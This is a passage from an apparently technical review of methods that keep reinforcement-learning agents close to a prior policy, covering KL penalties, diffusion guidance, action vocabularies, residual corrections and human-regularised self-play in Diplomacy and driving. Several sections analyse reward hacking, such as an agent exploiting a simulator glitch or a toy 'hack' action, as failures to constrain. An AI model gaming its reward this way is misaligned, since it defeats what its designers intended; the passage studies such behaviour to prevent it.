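This makes α equal to (1 − λ)/λ, with squared distance in place of KL divergence. Equal changes in λ can therefore change α by very different amounts. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers α from 9 to 1, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers α from 1 to about 0.11.

Two details of the training proved important. The researchers draw λ from a distribution that places about 64% of the draws within 0.01 of 0 or 1, since the policy has to learn the extremes thoroughly but can interpolate between them fairly easily. They also add a penalty at λ = 0 for differing from the recorded actions themselves. Without this penalty, simulated runs reach situations missing from the log, where staying close to the clone does not guarantee staying close to the real controller.

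LION was tested on 16 datasets from a simulated industrial system with delayed rewards and hidden variables. The datasets came from bad, mediocre and optimised controllers, with varying proportions of random actions mixed in. The learned policy moved steadily further from the old controller as the dial went from 0 to 1, while return usually rose to a single peak and then fell. On 13 datasets, the best dial setting matched or beat the best earlier method, and on the other three it came close, but an operator would still have to find that setting.

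The researchers suggest setting the dial cautiously. The operator starts at 0, raises it by 0.05 at a time, and goes back one step as soon as the return drops. They tried the same procedure with an earlier method, MOPO, which required training a separate policy for every setting. Returns are negative, so returns closer to zero are better.

| Old controller and share of random actions | Final dial setting (LION) | Return, LION | Return, MOPO |
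|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, 40% | 1.0 | −102.4 | −107.2 |
| Mediocre, none | 0.2 | −70.8 | −87.8 |
| Optimised, 60% | 0.35 | −58.9 | −72.4 |

The separately trained MOPO policies often behaved very differently after a small change in the setting, so the search tended to stop early. A single network's behaviour changes more smoothly as the setting changes. The final settings range from 0.2 to 1.0, which again suggests that no one value would have suited all three systems.

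LION depends on a good clone and accurate models. The researchers expect difficulties if several human operators with different habits produced the log, or if an action's effects appear so late that prediction errors accumulate. They did not manage to combine LION with long-term value estimates, which might have helped with late effects.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues had already trained single policies that each covered a range of weights. On nine offline control tasks, they compared this kind of policy at its best weight with the best of several policies, each trained for one weight. The single policy scored higher on all nine tasks with one version of their algorithm and on six with another. The same approach did not work well with the method that adds the two goals together.

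### Guidance weights on diffusion policies

Diffusion and flow policies, which turn random noise into an action step by step, allow a similar dial without a random λ in training. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, train one network on recorded actions that carry a label, good or bad. In a tenth of the training examples they hide the label, so the network also learns to imitate the recordings as a whole. When the policy runs, each step combines two predictions of how to change the noisy action:

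(1 − w) · prediction without a label + w · prediction for "good".

When the guidance weight w is 0, the policy follows the prior. At 1 it imitates the good actions, and above 1 it exaggerates the difference between the good actions and the rest. Zhu and colleagues' improved reference is an example of this technique, which image generators also use to follow prompts more closely.

In theory, guidance gives a policy proportional to π₀(a|s) · f(a)^w, where f(a) is proportional to the probability that the label for action a is "good". An action's advantage is how much better it is than the prior's average. If f(a) is proportional to exp(advantage), the policy is the tilted prior with α = 1/w. Frans and colleagues prove that the policy gets at least as much reward as the prior if the advantages are correct and f is non-negative and never falls as the advantage rises.

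Their experiments on learning from reward use a cruder label, though. An action counts as good if its estimated advantage is zero or more, so f is either 1 or 0, and raising it to a positive power changes nothing. In the three-action example, the ideal guided policy is therefore the same for every w above zero, and it matches the result of one round of Siegel and colleagues' step filter, with the hack at 1%. Changing w still improved results in practice, as the researchers acknowledge. Designers can therefore usefully tune w, but they cannot tell from its value how many nats the policy has moved.

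Their method scored highest or tied for highest on 13 of 17 simulated robot tasks. In one assembly task it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 16% for the best alternative they tested. Performance generally rose with the weight w up to a point and then deteriorated. One training run was enough for all values of w, but they still had to run the policy in the simulator at five values to find the best one for each task.

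A second version needs no estimate of reward, so guidance can't amplify errors in one. The network learns to imitate recordings both with and without information about the goal that the recorded behaviour later reached, and guidance exaggerates the difference between the two outputs. A badly specified goal could still lead to unintended behaviour. With w fixed at 3, success rose from 4% to 30% in a very large maze and from 13% to 37% in a task that involved moving a cube using camera images, but fell from 10% to 7% with two cubes.

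*Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (2025) extends guidance, with its adjustable strength, to policies that learn from their own trials and output an action directly instead of removing noise step by step.

### Letting a program turn the dial

An engineer who supervises many machines may not have time to adjust λ for each one. In *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2023) compared seven ways to automate the search for LION's λ, using the 16 industrial datasets and three from simulated walking or swimming robots. They measured the return at the final setting, the best return within a limited number of trials, and how far performance fell below the old controller's during the search.

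The cautious rule from the LION study almost never did worse than the old controller, but it stopped too early and had the lowest final return of the seven methods. A relaxed version continues until return drops below the old controller's level, then goes back to the best setting so far. It was nearly as safe, and its final return was close to the best. But it needs many small steps and did much worse when trials were limited. In that case, a method that spreads its trials across the whole range of settings from the start worked best, though it sometimes ran the system at bad settings.

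All seven searches are guided by the return they observe, so they work only as well as that return reflects what the designers want. In the three-action example, weakening the prior's pull until the agent optimises freely raises the proxy reward steadily from 1.10 to 5. The cautious rule and its relaxed version both stop only when the reward drops. It never does, so they end at the setting where the agent always hacks. An operator who watches the machine itself could strengthen the pull again at the first sign of the hack, provided the hack is visible and has not yet done permanent damage.

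## Building the prior into the agent's choice of actions

An agent under a penalty can still take any action in the prior's support if the proxy reward for it is high enough, whatever the value of α. Other methods build the prior into the part of the agent that produces actions, so the agent's choices take effect only through the prior. In the stricter versions, this construction limits how far the agent can depart from the prior, whatever the reward.

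### A vocabulary of recorded movements

The strictest way to build in the prior is to have the agent pick from a short list of movements learned from recordings. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such lists for a simulated robot hand in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*. The hand had four tasks: opening a door, hammering a nail, turning a pen and moving a ball. For each task, the researchers had 25 successful human demonstrations and used 22 for training and 3 for testing.

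Their method, macro action quantization (MAQ), cuts the training demonstrations into overlapping snippets of eight or nine consecutive actions. An encoder network converts a snippet m, together with the situation in which it began, into a vector e. A codebook holds 8 or 16 vectors of the same length, and the method replaces e with the nearest of them, e_k. A decoder network then tries to rebuild the snippet from e_k and the situation. With m̃ for the rebuilt snippet, training minimises

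‖m − m̃‖² + ‖sg[e] − e_k‖² + 0.25 · ‖e − sg[e_k]‖².

The update treats any quantity marked sg as fixed. The term with sg[e] therefore moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's output, and the term with sg[e_k] keeps the encoder's output near the entry. All this takes less than five minutes.

From then on, the agent only picks an entry. The decoder converts that entry and the current situation into, say, nine actions, the hand performs all nine, and the agent picks again. A run lasts 200 steps, so an agent with 16 entries makes about 22 picks, which allows 16²², or about 3 × 10²⁶, possible sequences. The agent can combine recorded movements in orders that nobody demonstrated, but it cannot make a movement that the decoder does not produce, however large the reward.

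With so few entries, the vocabulary mostly leaves out rare behaviour, whether it is a hack or a discovery. A movement that makes up one snippet in a thousand adds almost nothing to the average loss, so it is unlikely to get its own entry. But nothing discourages the agent from repeating existing entries, so a boat racer with a vocabulary of ordinary turns and accelerations could still circle in the lagoon. The decoder is also less strict than a list of recordings. Because it is a neural network, in situations far from the demonstrations its output may not resemble anything a person did.

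The table shows results with RLPD, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that draws half of its training data from recordings and half from its own trials. The similarity score measures how closely the order of situations in a run matches the order in the test demonstrations, allowing for differences in speed. A random agent scores 0, and a run that is as close to the test demonstrations as they are to each other scores 1. The scores for the training demonstrations are calculated from the distances that Guo and colleagues list.

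| Task | Similarity, training demonstrations | Similarity, RLPD | Similarity, RLPD with MAQ | Success, RLPD | Success, RLPD with MAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.76 | 96% | 93% |
| Hammer | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.68 | 100% | 56% |
| Pen | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 62% | 42% |
| Moving a ball | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 14% | 17% |

On three tasks, the agent with the vocabulary came about as close to the test demonstrations as other human runs did, or closer. Plain RLPD used the same recordings as extra training data, but on three tasks its movements were no more human-like than a random agent's. This fits the earlier point that adding demonstrations to the training data does not keep an agent close to the demonstrated behaviour.

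On the door task, the plain RLPD agent pressed the handle with the back of the hand while pulling the door. One viewer thought the hand was "glitching" through the handle. If so, the agent was exploiting a flaw in the simulator, and the vocabulary prevented this but lowered the success rate by three percentage points. The researchers did not investigate this or test the method with a reward they knew to be flawed.

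Nineteen people also watched pairs of videos, one of a human demonstration and one of an agent, and picked the one they thought was the human. They wrongly picked RLPD with MAQ 39% of the time and plain RLPD 24% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The hammer task shows that a vocabulary of human action snippets can put faster solutions out of reach. People took 451 steps on average to drive in the nail, but the benchmark stops every run at 200. Plain RLPD found a faster way, whereas an agent whose snippets all move at human speed cannot simply speed them up. Raising the limit to 450 steps increased success with MAQ from 56% to 72%. Plain RLPD reached 100% in 200 steps, so tempo explains only part of the gap.

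The vocabulary raised both success and similarity for algorithms that had struggled with these tasks. Averaged over the four tasks, success rose from 14% to 39% with IQL, which first trains on the recordings alone, and from 19% to 28% with SAC, which otherwise uses no recordings. The length of the snippets mattered more for success than for similarity. With RLPD, average similarity was 0.10 without the vocabulary, 0.46 with snippets of one action and 0.56 with snippets of nine. Lengthening the snippets from one action to nine raised success from 25% to 52%.

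When Guo and colleagues built the vocabulary from only the quarter of demonstrations with the lowest rewards, success on the door task fell from 93% to 3%. A random quarter gave 48%, so both the number of demonstrations and their quality mattered. On the pen task, success fell from 42% to 20% with the worst quarter, although they describe it as stable across such changes.

### More choices for the agent, but no new movements

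*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) adds a second codebook. With RLPD, its method, HiMAQ, replaces the encoder's output with the nearest of 64 fine entries, then passes the coarse entry nearest to that one, out of 16, to the decoder. The agent chooses among the 64 fine entries, but each maps to one of the 16 coarse entries. The hand therefore still has at most 16 movements available in any situation, and the limit on departure is as tight as with a single codebook of 16 entries.

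With RLPD, average success rose from 52% to 61%, still below the 68% of the agent without a vocabulary. Average similarity rose from 0.56 to 0.62. With IQL, average success rose from 39% to 68%. About three quarters of that gain came from the hammer task, where success rose from 0% to 87%. With 32 fine entries instead of 64, success on that task reached only 27%. Most of the gains in similarity are small compared with the differences between the three training runs for each task.

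In a new test, 22 viewers mistook RLPD with HiMAQ for the human 43% of the time, compared with 37% for RLPD with MAQ and 25% for plain RLPD. These percentages are based only on clips from each agent's five best runs, ranked by success and human-likeness.

Two further tests suggest why the second codebook helps. When the agent picked directly among the 16 coarse entries, with the same decoder, success fell from 61% to 51%. The available movements were identical, so the 64 fine entries must have made learning easier. When the researchers instead trained a decoder on the fine entries, which allows up to 64 different movements, success fell to 52% and similarity to 0.53.

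### Steering a frozen policy through its noise

In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, the agent chooses the starting noise of a frozen diffusion policy, so it picks from a continuous range of actions instead of a list. The frozen policy is a function G(s, w) of the situation s and the noise w. If w is drawn from a standard normal distribution, G behaves like the prior. Whichever w the agent chooses, it can only take actions that G can produce in that situation.

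Designers can narrow the range further by limiting the size of w. In the earlier example with a usual act, an improvement and a hack, suppose w is a single number. G might match the prior's probabilities by producing the usual act when w is below 1.28, the improvement when w is between 1.28 and 3.09, and the hack when w is above 3.09, which happens 0.1% of the time with random noise. Capping w at 3 would then rule out the hack and still let the agent choose the improvement every time. Its true reward would be 2, far more than with any KL penalty.

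This result depends entirely on which values of w G maps to the hack. A function that produced the hack for w between 0 and 0.0025 would also give it a probability of 0.1%, but limiting the size of w could not remove it without removing almost every other action. Imitation trains G to produce actions at the right frequencies, which does not guarantee that rare actions come from extreme values of w.

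A KL penalty on the agent's choice of noise is more dependable, because the divergence between the agent's actions and the prior's cannot exceed the divergence between their noise distributions. But its strength needs tuning, like that of any other penalty for departing from the prior.

An agent that steers a cloned policy by choosing its noise also has almost no choice of movement wherever the clone is wrongly certain, as the cup-grasping policy of He and colleagues was with unfamiliar images. Different noise then leads to nearly the same movement, even if that movement makes no sense there. The success rates reported for *WarmPrior* are evidence that steering can improve a cloned policy on its task, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the reward is flawed.

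The generative prior of Gao and colleagues does not confine the agent in this way, because their agent acts through a separate policy.

### Adding a bounded correction

In residual reinforcement learning, as Rana and colleagues describe it, the robot executes the sum of the prior's action and a learned correction:

a = ψ(s) + π(s),

where ψ is the prior and π the correction. If designers cap the correction at a size d, the executed action is never further than d from the prior's. Anything beyond that distance is out of reach, and no reward can buy a larger departure. Within the distance, nothing holds the agent back, so a hack that needs only a small correction will happen as often as it pays.

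The cap limits the correction at each step but not how far the agent can drift over many steps. For example, if a correction turns a car by 5 degrees and the car holds that heading at 10 metres per second, it moves sideways at about 0.87 metres per second and crosses a 3.5-metre lane in about four seconds. A prior cloned from human drivers would steer the car back, but a correction of the same size at every step could cancel this. In the same way, small shortfalls could add up for the insulin agent that gave slightly too little with each dose.

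A fixed d also means different things in different situations. If the agent keeps the prior's width, a correction of one standard deviation departs from the prior by 0.5 nats. Where people agreed more closely and the standard deviation is one tenth as large, a correction of the same absolute size departs by 50 nats.

*A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) combines the residual approach with steering by adding the agent's correction to the input of a frozen decoder. The researchers built this system, called SCAMPER, from 842 five-second recordings of freely moving rats. Its decoder converts a code of 16 numbers and the state of a simulated rat's body into torques at 38 joints. A "motion prior" predicts the code that would continue the current movement, and the agent can change each number in that code by at most 1. Training keeps the prior's standard deviation for each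 number between about 0.08 and 1, so this limit can be anywhere from 1 to about 12 standard deviations.

The researchers trained a separate agent for each target speed, rewarded only for running at that speed. The recordings contained no sustained or fast running, so they had no examples of trotting or galloping. The agents still trotted and galloped when the target speed was high enough. The table compares the agents with other recordings of real rats on 18 measures of gait, such as how long each foot stays on the ground. It gives the average distance from the real rats' mean, in units of their standard deviation, so lower is better.

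| Agent | Walk | Trot | Gallop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAMPER | 0.59 | 1.19 | 1.91 |
| MIMIC-MJX, an earlier system based on imitation | 1.28 | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Trained without recordings | 3.44 | 11.01 | 5.91 |

The agent trained without recordings also reached the target speeds, but with very unnatural movements. MIMIC-MJX never got above 0.5 metres per second. SCAMPER shows that an agent with a bounded correction can learn good behaviour outside its recordings, although its gallop was less accurate than its walk. The agent was probably able to gallop because a gallop puts leg movements that the decoder could already produce into a new rhythm.

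The choice of prior also affected which behaviors the agents could learn. A second prior fitted to the same recordings, called the behavior prior, switches more readily between activities such as walking, rearing and grooming. With corrections added to this prior, the agents never learned to gallop.

SCAMPER is designed mainly to produce natural movement. The researchers want to compare the simulated rat's internal activity with recordings from real brains, and strange movements would distort the comparison. Other residual methods are mainly meant to speed up learning. For instance, researchers have used them to let a robot start from a conventional controller and learn the effects of contact and friction that are hard to model by hand.

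### Taking turns at random

A mixture lets the prior and a free policy share control. In the simplest version, the policy chooses the action with probability p at each step and the prior chooses otherwise, so the combined agent follows

(1 − p) · π₀ + p · π.

The agent can move at most a share p of the probability, but it can put that share on any action, including those with zero probability under the prior. In the three-action example with p = 0.1, a policy trained on the proxy reward puts its whole share on the hack. The hack's probability rises to 10.1% and the true reward falls from 1.09 to 0.48. A policy that always chose the improvement could raise the true reward only to 1.18.

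In longer tasks, a fixed mixture favours short exploits over long techniques even more than a penalty does. With p = 0.1, the policy has a more than 99.99% chance of controlling at least one of 100 steps, so a single-step hack will almost certainly happen. A technique that needs the policy to control ten particular steps in a row succeeds about once in ten billion attempts.

Mixtures make more sense as a way to explore. At first, the prior acts most of the time and takes the agent to places where it can find reward, and the policy's share then grows. Once that share reaches 1, the prior no longer influences behaviour. Rana and colleagues criticise an earlier method of their own, which used a fixed schedule, because losing the prior's influence leaves the agent unprotected when it later enters unfamiliar situations.

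### Weighting by uncertainty

Their remedy, Bayesian Controller Fusion, decides at every step how much to trust the policy. The prior is a hand-written controller, but the same arithmetic would work with a cloned one. Both the controller and the policy suggest an action in the form of a bell curve, and the method multiplies the two curves. With means μ_ψ and μ_π and variances σ_ψ² and σ_π², the result is another bell curve with mean

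(μ_π σ_ψ² + μ_ψ σ_π²) / (σ_ψ² + σ_π²).

To estimate σ_π², the researchers train ten policies and combine the spread of each policy's action distribution with the disagreement between policies. If the controller's standard deviation is 0.5 and the policy's is 1, the policy gets 20% of the weight. If training reduces the policy's standard deviation to 0.1, its weight rises to 96%. The combined mean always lies between the controller's mean and the policy's, but there is no fixed limit on how far it can move from the controller's.

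The researchers simulated a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal between obstacles and an arm that had to reach a point while staying in poses from which it could easily keep moving. They report how much each method's return exceeded the controller's.

| Method | Navigation | Reaching |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Controller Fusion | 116% | 282% |
| Earlier mixture with a fixed schedule | 109% | 229% |
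| Residual correction | 95% | 110% |
| KL penalty with automatic weight | 21% | did not learn |

The residual agent did relatively badly at reaching, where the controller was furthest from the best behaviour. Rana and colleagues suspect that a correction cannot easily make such large changes. The poor result for the KL penalty comes from one automatic way of setting its weight, so it does not show that penalties in general are this restrictive.

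The method also has advantages on real robots. The researchers transferred their policies from simulation without further training. In an office, the navigation policy alone hit obstacles on both test routes. The controller alone took 274 and 277 seconds to finish them, and the combination took 135 and 117. The real arm reached its goal in 98.2% of attempts with either the controller or the combination, but in only 78.6% with the policy alone.

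Rana and colleagues' method falls back on the prior in unfamiliar situations, whereas the pull of Rudner and colleagues' Gaussian process weakens there. Both choices are reasonable for their kind of prior. Rana and colleagues assume that their controller is cautious everywhere, while a clone is reliable only near its recordings. If a clone replaced the controller, its suggestion and the learned policy's could both be poor in a new situation, and averaging them would not make the action safer.

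Averaging two good actions can still be dangerous. If the controller would pass an obstacle on the left and the policy would pass it on the right, and both are equally certain, the combined action drives the agent straight at it. The method also depends on the minimum width that designers set for the controller's bell curve. In the navigation task, standard deviations between 0.5 and 1 worked best. With much narrower curves, the policy had too little influence to learn, and with wider ones, the controller gave too little guidance.

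This method also gives weak protection against reward hacking. The weights depend on how certain the policy is of its action, not on whether the reward is correct. The method therefore does little to restrain an agent that has practised a hack thousands of times, because the agent will be very certain of it.

### A gate that the agent learns

In the rodent model, the agent decides when to use each of its two priors. The policy outputs a gate value along with its 16 corrections. When the value is above 0.7, the gate opens and the policy controls the rat by correcting the motion prior. When it is below 0.3, the gate closes and the rat follows random samples from the behavior prior, without corrections. Between 0.3 and 0.7, the gate keeps its previous state, which prevents constant switching.

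The researchers tested the learned gate on a foraging task with ten treats in a circular arena with a radius of 2 metres. The rat earns reward only when it reaches a treat and can smell treats only from nearby. In the hardest version, all treats are at least 1.5 metres from the start. An agent that could only correct the motion prior explored too little to solve the task when the treats were far away. With the learned gate, the agent mostly used the prior early in training, which let it wander around and find treats, and later relied almost entirely on corrections.

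To check whether a simpler rule could produce the same behaviour, the researchers also tried fixed schedules and fixed blends. The schedules switch control from the behaviour prior to the corrected motion prior at a set point in training. The blends average the two priors' codes throughout training and add the correction.

| Rule | Setting | Treats collected in the hardest version |
|---|---|---|
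| Schedule | Handover complete after 30% of training | 9.94 |
| Schedule | After 70% | 0 |
| Schedule | After 90% | 0 |
| Blend | 25% motion prior | 9.91 |
| Blend | 50% motion prior | 0 |
| Blend | 75% motion prior | 0 |

One schedule and one blend collected nearly every treat, so a learned gate is not necessary. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* agrees, but argues that the gate is useful because nobody has to find the right schedule or blend by hand. This is an advantage given how completely the other settings failed, but three settings of each rule are too few to tell how narrow the workable range is. Designers also still have to choose the gate's thresholds and bias it towards the behavior prior at the start.

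The agent can keep the gate open all the time, so the cap on the corrections still sets the largest possible departure. The agent also learns when to open the gate from the same reward as everything else. If a hack needed corrected movements and earned more reward than wandering, the agent would learn to keep the gate open for the hack, just as it did for the treats.

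## Human driving data as a reference for self-play

An ordinary KL penalty towards a small policy cloned from human driving data can make a simulated driver more compatible with human traffic. The best-measured case is the driving study by Cornelisse and colleagues. Their agents learn by self-play, in which copies of the agent's policy drive all the other cars. The other drivers improve along with the agent, and designers don't need a model of how other people drive.

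### Conventions that people do not share

In a two-player game such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that does not lose on average to anyone. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain that self-play no longer guarantees good results with people once players have to cooperate. Many conventions may work equally well, but people use only a few of them. For example, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, note that self-play agents have no reason to prefer one side of the road. Copies of one policy may also drive closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow.

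A weak pull towards a prior can determine which convention agents adopt at the start of training, yet be unable to change that convention later. Suppose two copies of an agent meet on a road, and each gets +1 if they follow the same convention and −1 if they crash. The prior comes from a country where people drive on the right, and gives that side 99% probability. While the partner still chooses at random, both sides earn the same, so under a policy-to-prior penalty the agent copies the prior and drives on the right. If both copies had already settled on the left, an agent that switched alone would crash. With a penalty weight of α = 0.1, the penalised objective would then favour staying on the left by about five million to one. At α = 1, it would favour the right by 13 to 1.

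More self-play training does not reliably prepare an agent for drivers that behave differently from it. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained drivers by plain self-play for 100 billion steps. These drivers almost never caused collisions with copies of themselves, but their collision rate among simple rule-based cars was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily with training. Adding reward terms for comfort and lane-keeping did not change this pattern. An earlier system, GigaFlow, overcame the problem without human data, but it needed nine individually tuned reward terms and 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving.

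### Diplomacy with human partners

Researchers first tested human-regularised self-play at scale in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres but can hardly win without helping one another. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and have to signal intentions through moves. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a planner with a KL penalty for diverging from a clone of human play. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the planner predicted human moves as accurately as the clone and scored much higher.

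Bakhtin and colleagues built this kind of planning into self-play and called the resulting agent Diplodocus. They replaced the single pull strength with a range from 0.0001 to 0.1, to represent players who follow human habits to different degrees. Diplodocus plans for partners from the whole range, but after the first turn it chooses its own moves at 0.0001, the weakest pull. It can therefore plan for human-like play from others without having to play much like a human itself.

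Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points in a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people. An equal share would be 14%. DORA, which had learned by self-play without human data, averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants with at least five games. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. Another agent started from a model trained to imitate human play but had no penalty for departing from it, and its play drifted away from human play during training. In separate games among programs, this agent scored 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for Diplodocus.

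### Training with half an hour of driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied the idea to driving, using 30 minutes of recorded human driving. In new scenes with replayed human traffic, the penalty for departing from human behaviour reduced collisions from 27.3% to 14.7%. Their simulator was so slow that 140 million training steps took five days, which made it hard to vary the amount of data.

The 2026 study used a much faster simulator and up to 50,000 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. Each scene supplies a road map and, for every road user, a starting position and a goal, which is the last place that road user reached in the recording. The agent earns +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road.

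To make the priors, the researchers cloned the driving of the recording car itself, with an expert human at the wheel. They used 67, 200, 1,200 or 12,000 scenes, which is roughly 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours or 30 hours. They then froze the prior and trained a new policy from scratch to minimise

standard reinforcement-learning loss + 0.075 · average KL(π₀ ‖ π).

The KL divergence from the prior to the policy, KL(prior ‖ policy), is averaged over the situations the agent itself gets into, so the prior also guides it where no recorded driver went. The penalty is separate from the reward, so it shapes each decision but doesn't teach the agent to avoid situations where it will later have to depart from the prior. Training took 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, and ran for 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

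For the main test, the agent drove one car in each of 10,000 new scenes while everyone else repeated their recorded movements. A run counted as a success if the agent reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road. A collision counted as the agent's fault if the agent was moving towards the other vehicle and that vehicle was in front of it.

| Driving data in the prior | Success, prior alone | Success, agent | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Off-road |
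|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 24.2% | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 37.1% | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 53.8% | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 66.6% | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of human driving data, the agent's at-fault collisions fell by two thirds. Total collisions fell by only about a quarter, because collisions that were not the agent's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. The agent also left the road more often, so its overall success hardly changed. SMART, an imitation model trained on the full dataset of about 52 days, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

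With the 10-minute prior, those other collisions reached 2.5%, raising the total above that of the agent without a prior. Replayed cars cannot brake, so they may run into the back of an agent that slows down or hesitates. The at-fault measure does not count these collisions against the agent, which is fair if a real driver would have stopped, but it may also make hesitant driving look safer than it is.

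### Slower driving and milder crashes

The collisions that the agent still caused were mostly milder. The study measures severity by how much a collision changes the agent's speed. Without a prior, 23.3% of at-fault collisions changed it by more than 15 miles per hour. With the prior, the share was 2.0%, and the largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second. The 2.0% is probably a single crash, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. (The study lists 62 at-fault collisions with the prior, but its percentages match 51, so it may have measured severity for only some of them.)

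Slower driving probably explains much of this. Agents without a prior finished a scene in 3.8 seconds (38 steps) on average, and agents with one took 6.4 seconds (64 steps). The recorded people took up to nine seconds to cover the same distance, so even the agents with a prior often drove faster than the people they imitated.

Discounting rewards speed, although the designers never asked for it. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal at step 64 instead of step 38 lowers its value by 23%. The prior partly corrected this flaw in the reward without an explicit speed limit. If a designer wanted the fastest safe driver, the prior's slowing effect would be a disadvantage.

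The agents also became more realistic, as measured by the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which compares the statistics of simulated and recorded motion. Their score rose from 0.680 without a prior to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data, but did not improve with more data. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of the prior limits realism. However, the prior's own success rate rose from 37% with 30 minutes of data to 67% with 30 hours, and the agents' realism stayed the same.

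The realism score is also an imperfect target. SMART had the highest score in the study, 0.755, despite causing more collisions than the agents with 30-minute priors. In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) found that the score can penalise a car for safely driving straight on where the recorded driver turned into a car park. When sensor noise makes recorded cars appear to collide, agents that repeat the collision score higher.

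### Why the agent could outdo its prior

The 30-minute prior completed 37% of scenes on its own, while the agent trained to stay close to it completed 97%. To see how this is possible, suppose a car is drifting towards the edge of the road and the prior steers back only 10% of the time. Steering back reaches the goal, for a reward of +1, and carrying on takes the car off the road, for a reward of −1. By the formula for the prior-to-policy penalty, the best policy at α = 0.075 steers back about 97% of the time. The prior has little influence where a mistake clearly and immediately lowers the reward, and much more where several safe actions earn similar rewards, as with many questions of style.

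The same calculation suggests one reason off-road driving increased. Under the prior-to-policy order, the agent cannot drop the prior's mistakes entirely, so it still continues towards the edge 3% of the time. In their earlier study, Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that off-road driving rose with the pull strength, which they attribute to the agent copying some of the clone's bad actions. The recordings may also contribute. When the 2026 researchers replayed the human drivers' actions in the simulator, rounding each to the nearest available action, the car left the road in 1.2% of scenes, about as often as the trained agents did.

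Cornelisse and colleagues point out that self-play exposes the agent to far more situations than the recordings contain. But they leave open exactly how reinforcement learning corrects the prior's mistakes, and how much the result depends on how certain the prior is or how well it drives on its own. They also have no way to predict how much human data another task would need. The failure of the 10-minute prior shows that even this task requires a minimum amount.

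Chang and colleagues tested the quality of the reference more directly. They kept self-play agents close to large imitation models, using the policy-to-prior order. The reference saw the whole scene, while each agent saw only its own surroundings. Realism rose from 0.710 with plain self-play to 0.741. With a much weaker reference, whose own realism was 0.64, the agents still reached 0.73. A poor reference can therefore still be a useful guide for an agent that also learns from the consequences of its actions.

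The type of pull toward the reference mattered more. Chang and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent for the log-probability of its actions under the reference. The policy-to-prior KL penalty contains this term, but it also rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. Without that second part, the agent concentrates on the reference's most likely actions. Realism was 0.69 with the log-probability reward, no better than with the task reward alone, and 0.73 with the KL penalty. It rose to 0.74 when they kept the KL penalty but removed the reward for reaching the goal. This suggests that the goal reward, which pushes the agent to hurry, may be one of the things limiting realism.

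### The untested pull strength

The 2026 study tests only two settings, a pull strength of 0.075 and no pull. It therefore cannot show whether a weaker pull would have kept most of the reduction in at-fault collisions with less off-road driving, or whether a stronger one would have increased realism further.

Earlier results give only a rough guide to choosing the weight. Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried nine weights from 0.001 to 0.2 and chose 0.06. At that weight, the agents' distance from the recorded human paths fell by about 60%, while the share of goals they reached fell by one percentage point. Chang and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 with a simple clone because larger values made training unstable. With their large reference models, they could raise it to 1.0 and get similar performance. The right weight evidently depends on the reference, so 0.075 is unlikely to suit every prior,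 or even all four in the study.

### The limits of replayed traffic

Replayed human traffic is a useful test of whether an agent fits in with what people did, but it cannot show how they would have responded to the agent. Agents can also be trained directly against replayed traffic. When Cornelisse and colleagues did this, at-fault collisions fell to 0.2–0.3%, lower than for any self-play agent in the table, but the same agents did worse when copies of themselves drove the other cars. A low collision rate against recordings is therefore weak evidence that an agent can coordinate with drivers who react.

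Self-play may not be the only way to get that ability. In *DriveZero* (2026), self-play drivers had twice as many training updates as a driver trained alone among recorded and rule-based cars, but did only about as well on average.

Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their agents among rule-based cars that brake to keep a safe gap. In the 200 scenes where the recorded paths crossed most often, the 30-minute prior reduced at-fault collisions with replayed traffic from 4.9% to 2.6%. With the reactive cars, it reduced them only from 3.8% to 2.8%, and the 3-hour prior reached 3.6%, within the margin of error of no improvement. The prior's benefit looks smaller when the other drivers can respond, although neither test used live human drivers.

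The figure of 30 minutes covers the driving that the prior imitates, but it also excludes the starting positions and goals from 50,000 scenes, which come from about 125 hours of recordings. When self-play used only ten scenes, an agent with the 30-minute prior caused collisions in 14% of test scenes, compared with 0.7% when it trained on all 50,000. Starting positions and goals are easier to collect than good demonstrations, but a project with only half an hour of recordings could not expect the same result.

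## Reference models in the training of language models

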